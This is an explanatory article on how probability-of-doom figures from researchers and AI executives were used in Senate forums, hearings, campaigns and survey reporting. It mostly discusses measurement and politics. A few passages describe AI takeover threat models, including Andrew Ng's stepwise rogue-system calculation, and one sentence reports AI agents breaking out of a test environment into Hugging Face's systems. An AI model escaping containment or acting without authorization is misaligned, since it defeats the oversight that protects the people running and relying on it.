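# How published probabilities of AI catastrophe have been used in policy campaigns and lawmaking

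## The risk figures and what it would mean for them to help or hurt

A risk figure is a published numerical probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some come from surveys of researchers, but the best known come from individuals, mostly computer scientists and heads of AI companies, who named a percentage in an interview or a post. Insiders call these personal estimates p(doom), for "probability of doom". People had used the term on web forums for more than a decade before newspapers picked it up in 2023. That year, OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of a technology he had helped invent.

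Since then, campaigners, expert witnesses and lawmakers have quoted risk figures when arguing over whether to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Opponents of regulation quote them too, usually to ridicule them. Even people who want strict rules disagree about whether the figures help their cause. The campaign group PauseAI keeps a public *List of p(doom) values* and uses it to recruit, while Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), urged everyone worried about AI to drop the term.

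### What "10 percent" leaves open

A complete estimate includes an outcome, a time span and the conditions under which it holds. Speakers rarely give all three, and the omissions matter more than the differences between the numbers.

People who give a p(doom) don't all mean the same outcome. Some mean extinction, while others, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and also a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, which people might survive. By "loss of control", AI researchers mean that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. This could lead to extinction, but need not.

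In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the same period. Both estimates appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a podcast interview, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent and the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at about 50 percent. TechRadar used the 50 percent figure in the headline of *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*

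This looseness can hide agreement as well as disagreement. A reader commenting on King's essay imagined two people who both think AI will very likely push humanity aside without killing it. One counts that as doom and says 90 percent, while the other counts only extinction, says 5 percent, and so seems like an optimist.

The time span does just as much. In December 2024 Hinton gave BBC Radio 4 a figure of "10% to 20%", which the Irish Examiner, in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, reported as the chance of human extinction within three decades. On September 9, 2026, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). The percentages look alike, but the later claim is much the graver one. If the danger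 were the same every year, a probability *p* over *T* years would correspond to a yearly risk *h* such that

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* = *p*.

A 10 percent risk over thirty years works out at about 0.35 percent a year, and a 10 percent risk over ten years at about 1.05 percent. Thirty years at the higher rate would add up to 27 percent, well above the top of Hinton's 2024 range. The assumption of a constant yearly risk is artificial, since most people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of machines smarter than humans, but it gives an idea of the scale. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, from AI Impacts, lists another pair of estimates from philosophers, with Joseph Carlsmith at more than 10 percent by 2070 and Toby Ord at 10 percent by 2120.

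Then there are the conditions. Suppose someone sees an even chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century, and a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it does. Leaving other routes to disaster aside,

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

That person can honestly give a p(doom) of 20 percent assuming superintelligence arrives, or 10 percent without that assumption. King lists both readings among the meanings of p(doom) in use.

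For a legislature, the most important assumption behind a risk figure is what governments will do in the meantime. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, notes on the group's list that the 60 percent he leaves for better outcomes consists largely of "we can pause". His 40 percent risk figure therefore already assumes some chance of political success. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares object to single numbers for a related reason. A high figure is a reason to despair if the person giving it thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, but a reason to change course if that person thinks the world can prevent it but won't. A lawmaker would want to know how much a given bill changes the probability, and the familiar figures don't show that.

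It can also be unclear whose judgment a speaker is reporting. Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50 percent, but his figure of 10 to 20 percent takes into account the views of other experts who are less worried.

### The estimates that travel furthest

Elon Musk's figure has changed from one report to another. Quartz quoted him as telling an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that AI was "most likely going to be great" and that the chance "it goes bad" was 10 to 20 percent. Quartz's opening sentence added "by the end of the decade", which is not in the quoted remark. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’*, reported the remark alongside the billions Musk was then raising for his own AI company, xAI. Two years later Axios gave his p(doom) as around 20 percent, which is the top of his earlier range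 but refers to a harsher outcome than the one he named.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100 percent, leaving no room for a middling future, so he was probably not dividing up the possibilities with much care. Axios' *Amodei on AI* explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is more specific than Amodei's "really, really badly".

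Yann LeCun is at the low extreme. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends. He tends to compare the risk to other dangers rather than give a percentage. PauseAI reports that he considers it less likely than an asteroid strike, and Axios that he considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

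The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at the other end of the range, with 99.99 percent or more. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, however, that number comes from Fridman's introduction. When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilization, Yampolskiy asked what the time frame was. Fridman proposed a hundred years, and Yampolskiy replied with an argument rather than a number, saying that permanent control of such a system would be a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion.

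| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Date | Where the speaker said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | December 2024 | BBC Radio 4, reported by the Irish Examiner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade | September 9, 2026 | BBC *Newsnight*, reported by NDTV Profit |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None in his quoted words | October 29, 2024 | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh, reported by Quartz |
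| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | September 17, 2025 | Axios AI+ DC Summit, reported by Axios |
| Yann LeCun | No number; "preposterously ridiculous" | AI as an existential threat | None | 2023 | BBC interview in Paris, reported by Digital Trends |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% "and many more nines" (the host's words) | AI destroys human civilization | "Eventually"; the host then proposed 100 years | 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast |

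### How the figures enter politics

Every remark in the table comes from an interview. The figures became political when other people used them for various purposes.

The most demanding use of a risk figure is as evidence for a measure, because the figure then has to be at least roughly right. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement argues that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone on the planet would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI at once. PauseAI makes a similar case with a list that places one trigger pull in Russian roulette, a risk of about 17 percent, between Amodei's and Musk's estimates and ends with an appeal to join the campaign. The reasoning is that experts give a certain probability of catastrophe, nobody would accept such odds from any other product, and the state should therefore step in. Supporting a particular bill takes a further argument,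 because an advocate can quote the same 10 percent figure in favor of a total ban or a modest duty to report accidents.

A number quoted to get attention doesn't need to be as accurate as one cited as evidence. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the *Guardian*, Hinton explained in October 2026 that he was not making a prediction and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over. If the number is meant only as a warning, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 5 percent or 20 percent. But a listener cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the speaker means it as a warning or as evidence, and campaigners who cite Hinton's number as evidence rely on its accuracy more than he does.

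The month before, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him publicly, putting the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios also said that 10 percent can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

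A legislator or journalist can also ask an expert about the figure. This gets the expert on the record, but in a form the expert may not have chosen. Amodei said "I really hate that term" before he answered. The questioner may also supply part of the answer. On *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, brought up the 10 percent and the ten-year timeframe, following Hubinger's claim. Hinton agreed that the estimate was not unreasonable. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported that he added it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent, but that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Headlines reported the number but mostly left out that caveat.

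Finally, opponents attack the risk figures. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's number as resting on neither science nor research, in remarks that 凤凰网 also carried. Two years earlier, King had described how critics call the number invented and then dismiss the danger along with it. In legislative debates, opponents usually call the danger a "speculative harm", meaning one that has not happened and whose likelihood nobody can measure from past cases. Opponents also question the motives of the companies whose staff quote high odds, accusing them of fear marketing or of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to their own advantage.

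### Helped or hurt, and how anyone could tell

Quoting a risk figure can help a cause in one way and hurt it in another, so its effects on attention, opinion and law need to be judged separately. Attention means whether the press, the public and legislators notice the danger. Opinion means what they then believe and want, including how much they trust the people quoting the figure. In lawmaking, quoting a figure helps if it leads a legislature to pass a measure, or a stronger version of one, that it would not otherwise have passed. It hurts if a bill fails or loses provisions because the figure made its supporters look unserious. More attention does not necessarily lead to favorable opinion or legislation. King expects an unfamiliar kind of number attached to an unfamiliar danger to put listeners off both, and if he is right, wider publicity could reduce support.

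Attention is the easiest effect to document. View counts measure it, and press coverage and hearing transcripts record who quoted what and when. These records don't show whether a senator who cites Hinton was persuaded by him or wanted a number to support a view she already held.

The best tool for studying opinion is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents different texts and can therefore attribute differences in their answers to the texts. A before-and-after study, which measures the same people or population before and after an event with no randomized comparison group, is weaker because something else that happened in between might explain the change. Even a good experiment on the public can't fully show how legislators will respond, since they also have parties, donors and lobbyists to think about.

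Evidence about law is the hardest to find. A case study can follow a bill through its drafts and match the changes to arguments made at the time. Comparing jurisdictions can show whether similar laws appear where hardly anyone quotes a risk figure, but the comparison is rough because countries differ in many other ways. Legislators can say what persuaded them, and they know things no outsider does, but they also have reasons to prefer a respectable account of their motives.

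A law's passage after a risk figure is published is only weak evidence that the figure helped pass it. If a legislature had passed a strict AI law in the months after Hubinger's post, other causes would have been plausible. Axios noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers. That summer, AI agents had also broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which Hinton mentioned in the *Guardian* interview. Such an incident, meaning a recorded real event in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorization, could have persuaded legislators even if no one had published a probability. So could a capability demonstration, a test or live display of what a system can already do, offered as evidence of risk. These events may also raise both experts' estimates and the demand for regulation, without either causing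 the other. And a committee may decide to legislate first, then invite the witnesses with the most alarming numbers.

A figure's effect also has to be separated from that of the warning that comes with it. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he gave odds of over 10 percent. The warning might have spread just as widely without the odds. Crediting or blaming the number requires knowing what effect the same warning, from the same person, would have had without it.

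## Risk figures in the US Congress, 2023 to mid-2026

Some of the gravest warnings about AI that senators heard in 2023 described how bad the outcome could be but not how likely it was. In May, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, confronted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with Altman's earlier words about AI as a threat to humanity. When the subcommittee returned to AI on July 25, Yoshua Bengio quoted another of Altman's remarks to the Senate: "if this technology goes wrong, it could go terribly wrong."

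The official transcript of the July hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), begins with Blumenthal describing what he had heard from people in Connecticut and around the country. They kept using the word "scary", and the science-fiction image of a machine out of control held their attention. He told the three witnesses that their written testimony reinforced those fears, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction". He had already concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency.

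None of the witnesses put a probability on extinction in his opening statement. Amodei listed threats to humanity from autonomous models as a long-term risk but focused on a nearer one, saying there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. His statement included nothing like the 25 percent figure he gave Axios two years later. Bengio said human-level AI might be only a few years or decades away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control, and compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens.

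The numbers in these statements were dates and sums of money. Russell estimated that general-purpose AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Early in the questioning, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, pressed Amodei on what percentage of Anthropic Google owned. Bengio's timeline, which listeners can easily mistake for a risk figure, concerns when human-level AI might arrive. Someone who expects it in five years may still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

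Even without a percentage, Blumenthal proposed strong measures: licenses for companies developing high-risk AI, outside audits, and limits on uses in elections and nuclear warfare. He could defend most of these without mentioning extinction, and he named job losses as potentially one of the worst nightmares. Hawley's nightmare was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI. For these two senators, at least, a warning without a number was enough to keep extinction on the agenda, alongside dangers that voters already understood.

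### Schumer asks for the number

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, had decided that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, so he and three colleagues ran nine private "AI Insight Forums". The eighth, held on December 6, 2023, was on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Schumer began by asking all seventeen participants for their p(doom) and its optimistic counterpart, "p(hope)". The question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and each participant had thirty seconds or less to answer.

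At that pace the whole round would have taken under nine minutes. The question isn't in Schumer's prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). In it, he promises a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and asks the guests to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power. One participant told a reporter that the round was "kind of surreal" (Axios, *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*). Answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't give his own p(doom).

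The forum was private, so the answers are known only from what participants told journalists afterwards. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a figure "somewhere in the double digits". He told Miller that he saw little use in pinning it down further, because he considered the odds of a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette all unacceptably high.

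Russell refused to give a probability, telling Miller that the threat is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are deciding what will happen rather than forecasting it like the weather. A senator who asks for a p(doom) is partly asking the witness to predict what the Senate will do. Still, a legislature needs some probabilities to weigh a costly rule.

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also declined to name a figure. She said her estimate was in the same range as for other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator.

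Russell said that a number of participants put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. No one has published a tally, so his account is hard to check. If the correlation is real, the financial interest could also have followed from the belief, since people who expect AI to be safe are more likely to invest in it. Participants who said "zero" in a thirty-second answer might have meant that catastrophe was impossible, or only that it was too unlikely to bother with.

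Schumer seemed reassured afterward. He said some participants he had expected to be worried about catastrophe were less alarmed than he had thought, and the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that he described the panel's approach as calmer than the warnings from many other AI experts. Attendees told the same paper that the room was clearly split over how serious the danger was. Asking everyone for a number may therefore have made the danger look smaller to Schumer, because the panel's views were mixed and so were its answers. His remarks don't show how much of this effect came from the numbers and how much from the two hours of discussion around them.

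Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts as having attended any part of the session. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) called research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) "key to decreasing existential risk", but he didn't say how large that risk was. Mike Rounds, a Republican host, told reporters that the group was considering five or six bills. He wouldn't name them because he hoped committees would treat them as their own. The hosts later published the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which presents the forums as groundwork for understanding the choices ahead.

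### What the participants put in writing

Participants could also submit up to five pages in writing before the forum, and statements from fifteen of the seventeen participants appear in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon all wanted strict regulation but gave no probability of catastrophe in their statements, while Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who thought the fears "vastly overhyped", gave one.

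Ng's number comes from a short calculation. To estimate the chance that AI takes over and wipes out humanity within a hundred years, Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, breaks the disaster into three steps. First, a leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, which he puts at less than 0.1 percent. Next, the other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, at less than 1 percent. Finally, the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, also at less than 1 percent. Multiplying them gives

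0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. At that rate, Ng notes, this route to extinction would take about a billion years on average. He presents the calculation as an illustration of method and calls some of its assumptions debatable.

Unlike a bare p(doom), this method lets a reader see where to disagree. The second and third numbers have to be probabilities *given* that the earlier steps have happened. If a system goes rogue because of a flaw in the way every company trains its models, the other systems may have the same flaw and would then offer poor protection. If the second and third steps each had a 50% chance under those conditions, the final probability would rise to one in four thousand, with Ng's first number unchanged. That first number is also doubtful as an estimate for a whole century, because he supports it with the good behavior of the systems of 2023.

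Even so, small corrections cannot close the gap between Ng and Bourgon, because any double-digit percentage is at least a million times Ng's result. Although Bourgon can ignore the difference between a coin flip and Russian roulette, a senator who had just heard both men could hardly ignore a gap this large.

Bourgon's written case is starker than the answer he gave in person. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argues that AI will advance beyond human level and that no one understands how current systems work. He writes that human extinction is the "most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. This claim is conditional, so his overall p(doom) could be lower. He wanted a global coalition to delay such systems until scientists agree that they are safe, with governments controlling the chips needed to train them.

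Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, concedes that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. But he says all the academic work he knows of suggests that catastrophe is "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He argues that anyone building an AI system powerful enough to be catastrophic should have the same duty as a drug company, which must show that its product is safe before selling it. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, draws the parallel with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. On this view, opponents can't win by showing that the danger is unproven, because developers have to prove that their systems are safe.

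In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a Senate forum that people who predict the end of humanity often offer "minimal or no data". His first heading names "AI Doomerism" itself as a threat, and he argues that acting on their fears would produce rules that stifle innovation and favor large companies. Asking for data is reasonable, but Casado gives none for his own claim that recent advances have "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. Bengio, Bourgon and Russell all told the same forum that nobody understood how these systems work.

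Omaar (2023) makes the more careful argument, which is only partly against acting. She accepts that very advanced AI could in theory destroy humanity by accident, through deliberate misuse, or by upsetting something like the nuclear balance. She objects to talk of "God-like AI", which she thinks conveys a story more than facts. She recounts how people feared, both before and after the Large Hadron Collider started up, that the particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. It didn't, and she writes that halting physics research to avoid the possibility would have been misguided.

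However, the collider shows only that one fear was groundless, and Omaar's own discussion of an international panel on AI safety gives a reason to doubt the comparison. She agrees with critics that such a panel, modeled on the one for climate change, would struggle because scientists understand the mechanisms of climate change well, while research on AI safety is still young. Particle physics is also better understood than AI safety, so nobody can dismiss the danger from AI with much confidence.

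She says policymakers will have to contend with the possible risks of AGI because some experts warn of it, others scoff, and policymakers can't know which group is right. She proposes a new institute, an idea that borrows from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, design tests for it, watch for its arrival, and plan what to do and whom to tell. A senator could support the institute without believing any particular risk figure, but it would have no power to stop anything.

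| Written statement | How it describes the danger | What it asks of government |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | "A distinct possibility, not a remote one" | Power to halt development; proof of safety before full training and deployment; a regulator's off-switch |
| Russell | "Unacceptable risk" at current levels of safety | Proof of safety before release; removal of systems that copy themselves or break into other computers |
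| Bourgon | Extinction "most likely" if smarter-than-human AI precedes a solution to alignment | Licensing of frontier AI; a registry of advanced chips; a global coalition |
| Omaar | "Grandiose, uncertain claims" | An institute to detect AGI and plan a response |
| Ng | One in ten million over a century, as an illustration | Rules for applications instead of models; money for agencies to quantify risks |
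| Casado | Predictions with "minimal or no data" | Protection for open-source AI; no licensing |

According to the research institute Data & Society (2023), its director, Janet Haven, told senators that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks is to address the harms AI already does to Americans. Okezue Bell, the president of the advocacy group Fidutam, told Miller that many in the room had made similar arguments. Legislators who take this advice don't need a probability of catastrophe, but their rules may do little about loss of control.

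### Sanders brings the number himself

Blumenthal's subcommittee continued to hear from AI company insiders at its hearing on September 17, 2024. The witnesses included William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). In the Senate in 2026, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, quoted a more recent remark by Toner that AI companies were "deadly serious" about building machines to outperform humans at everything, and about not knowing whether they could control them. The quoted remark included no percentage.

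Sanders quoted it at a panel he convened on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026. The China newsletter Pekingnology published the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In his opening speech, Sanders also cited Hinton's figure as a "10 to 20% chance for AI to wipe us out", leaving out the 30-year time frame that Hinton had given in 2024. He then based his first question on the number, asking the panel whether people like Hinton were exaggerating.

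Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied, "No, they're not exaggerating it." He thought the risk was likely to be "a lot higher than 20%". His figure was for the end of "civilization as we know it", a different outcome from Hinton's, and it assumed that the world goes ahead with completely unregulated AI. He called it his professional opinion, based on a paper his group had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but he didn't explain how the paper led to the number. Instead he invited the audience to visit the zoo in Washington and notice whether the smartest species was in the cages, a comparison that illustrates the worry but doesn't support any particular probability.

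David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, gave an even higher estimate. He reminded Sanders that Hinton's personal estimate was closer to 50 percent, cited surveys of AI researchers, and put the risk above 50 percent "if we don't do anything". He later said that even a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years would be "insane" and reason enough to stop. His conclusion, like Bourgon's in 2023, therefore didn't depend on his own estimate being right.

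The two guests who joined from China gave no percentages. Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that the danger was real and said provably 100 percent safe AI might be impossible. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said the great uncertainty about AI risks was one reason international cooperation had been weak.

Tegmark's number is best treated as a remark at a senator's event, not as sworn testimony to a committee. The transcript reads like an informal panel. Sanders thanks people for coming out "tonight" and mentions "our viewers", no other senator speaks, and nobody takes an oath, though Amodei, Bengio and Russell had to in July 2023. An automatically generated summary, Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026), has caused some confusion by filing the event as a hearing of the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions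 committee and attributing Tegmark's words to an unnamed witness.

The choice of guests also affected the numbers. Sanders introduced Tegmark as the organizer of the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and Krueger as the initiator of a statement on extinction risk. Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement on stopping superintelligence. The panel included no skeptics like Ng, Casado and Omaar, whom Schumer had heard from. When Sanders asked whether 10 to 20 percent was too high, the two people who answered with numbers both thought it was too low.

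The criticism that followed was about cooperation with China. According to Pekingnology, Fox News wrote of "cozying up" to Chinese officials, a *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against letting any country but the United States set the global standard for AI. In that account, none of them disputed the percentages. This may mean that the figures did Sanders no harm, or just that the Chinese guests gave his opponents something easier to attack. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering AI as a topic for a summit between their presidents. The panel deserves little credit for that, since Sanders mentioned an earlier news report of the idea during the discussion.

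He also told the audience that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, and Krueger found it appalling that senators hadn't had the conversation. Less than two and a half years earlier, Schumer had opened a session on that threat by asking seventeen people for their odds, but the session had apparently made little impression even on a senator who cared about the subject.

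### Who supplied the figures, and who left them out

Both times percentages were spoken, a senator had raised the subject. Schumer asked his guests for figures; some gave double-digit percentages, some said zero and some declined to answer. Sanders brought a figure and asked experts to confirm it. The figures are therefore unlikely to have first alerted either man to the danger, since each already knew enough to ask. They may have influenced listeners more, whom Sanders wanted to convince that the fear was "not just Bernie Sanders talking".

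In prepared statements, experts who advocated strict rules tended to leave out percentages. Amodei, Bengio and Russell did so in their opening statements in July 2023, and Bengio, Russell and Bourgon did so in writing that December. Their proposals help explain the omission, because Congress can require companies to prove that their systems are safe without first agreeing on the odds of extinction.

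Once such a law is in force, though, the odds matter again, because a regulator has to decide how much risk counts as safe. Miller lists "risk thresholds" among the subjects of the December forum. Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who hosted it with Schumer, told reporters afterwards that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a method for measuring them. Ng had made nearly the same request, asking Congress to fund bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy, and to require them to work out realistic scenarios and estimate the chance of each. Under his plan, federal agencies, rather than whichever experts a senator had invited, would have produced the probabilities and written out the steps for others to check.

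## Risk figures in open letters, campaigns and commissioned reports

Ng wanted public agencies to estimate the chance of each disaster. Campaigners have mostly relied on surveys instead, above all a series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace, who leads the series, has asked AI researchers for their guesses four times since 2016. Her surveys are the source of one of the most repeated claims in the debate, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. The claim was first based on 162 answers to one of several questions, and few people who repeat it describe the outcome in the words the researchers were shown.

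### What AI Impacts asked

The 2023 survey took place in October, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It went to around 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, took part. Small changes in wording can greatly change answers to questions like these, so Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

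| Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances (the general wording) | 149 answers; median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers; median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI (the control wording) | 162 answers; median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers; median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 655 answers; median 5%, mean 14.4% |

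The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.2 percent, the same as for the 1,321 people who got the general wording in 2023. The median is the middle answer, while the mean also depends on how high the highest answers are. Either is a fair summary, but a reader needs to know which one a speaker is using.

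People who got the control wording gave higher probabilities than people asked about AI catastrophe in general. This is strange because a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than the whole category. In 2023 the two means were 3.2 points apart, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance is a poor explanation. Perhaps naming a specific way for things to go wrong made the disaster easier to imagine. In both years, only the control wording had a median of 10 percent.

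For a broader question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent probability among long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022, 48 percent of 559 people gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance. A year later, 38 percent of 2,704 people did.

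### From 162 answers to "half of AI researchers"

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, were already known for warning about social media in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In March 2023 they gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They stated on one of their opening slides that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10 percent or greater chance of humans going extinct from our inability to control AI.

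The mention of control suggests that the figure comes from the 2022 question, which 162 people answered. A median of 10 percent means that at least half of the respondents gave 10 percent or more, so the arithmetic is right. But the "half of AI researchers" were about 81 people who had published at one of two conferences. Harris and Raskin also left out disempowerment, which some respondents may have mainly had in mind, and used the higher of the two available medians.

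They soon gave other versions of the claim. A transcript of their interview with NBC's Lester Holt, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Video Link*, has Holt saying that Raskin pointed to a survey in which "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance. That better fits the broader question, on which 48 percent of 559 people gave such an answer. In a *New York Times* essay the same month, written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they did include disempowerment, but attributed the result to half of more than 700 people surveyed. The AI Impacts survey had 738 respondents, but most never saw the control wording.

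The essay also asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. The comparison conveys the stakes well, but it makes the 10 percent sound like a measurement. Aircraft engineers can base such an estimate on tests and the record of earlier planes, while the AI researchers had no comparable record.

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, journalists made new mistakes, some of which made the danger look smaller. Gizmodo's *Researchers say chance AI will cause human extinction* said that leading scientists saw a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median for the question about control was 10 percent. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called 5 percent the mean, but the mean was more than three times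 as high. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* was more accurate, reporting that roughly half of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment", and that the share depended on how the question was posed.

Even "greater than 10%" is slightly wrong, and the mistake began with the researchers. In one passage, Grace and colleagues wrote that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave *more than* 10 percent. If 51.4 percent of a group had done so, that group's median would have been above 10 percent, but no group's median was. Elsewhere, the paper says "at least" 10 percent, which fits the medians, as does the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. "At least" includes respondents who answered exactly 10 percent, and there could be many of them because it is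 such a natural answer.

Readers could also disagree about whether 5 percent was a lot. In *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), IT Brew asked Grace whether the figure was good or bad news, and she said, "I think it's totally bad news."

### The newer survey and Aaron Scher's 10 percent

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. For the general wording, the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to give round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

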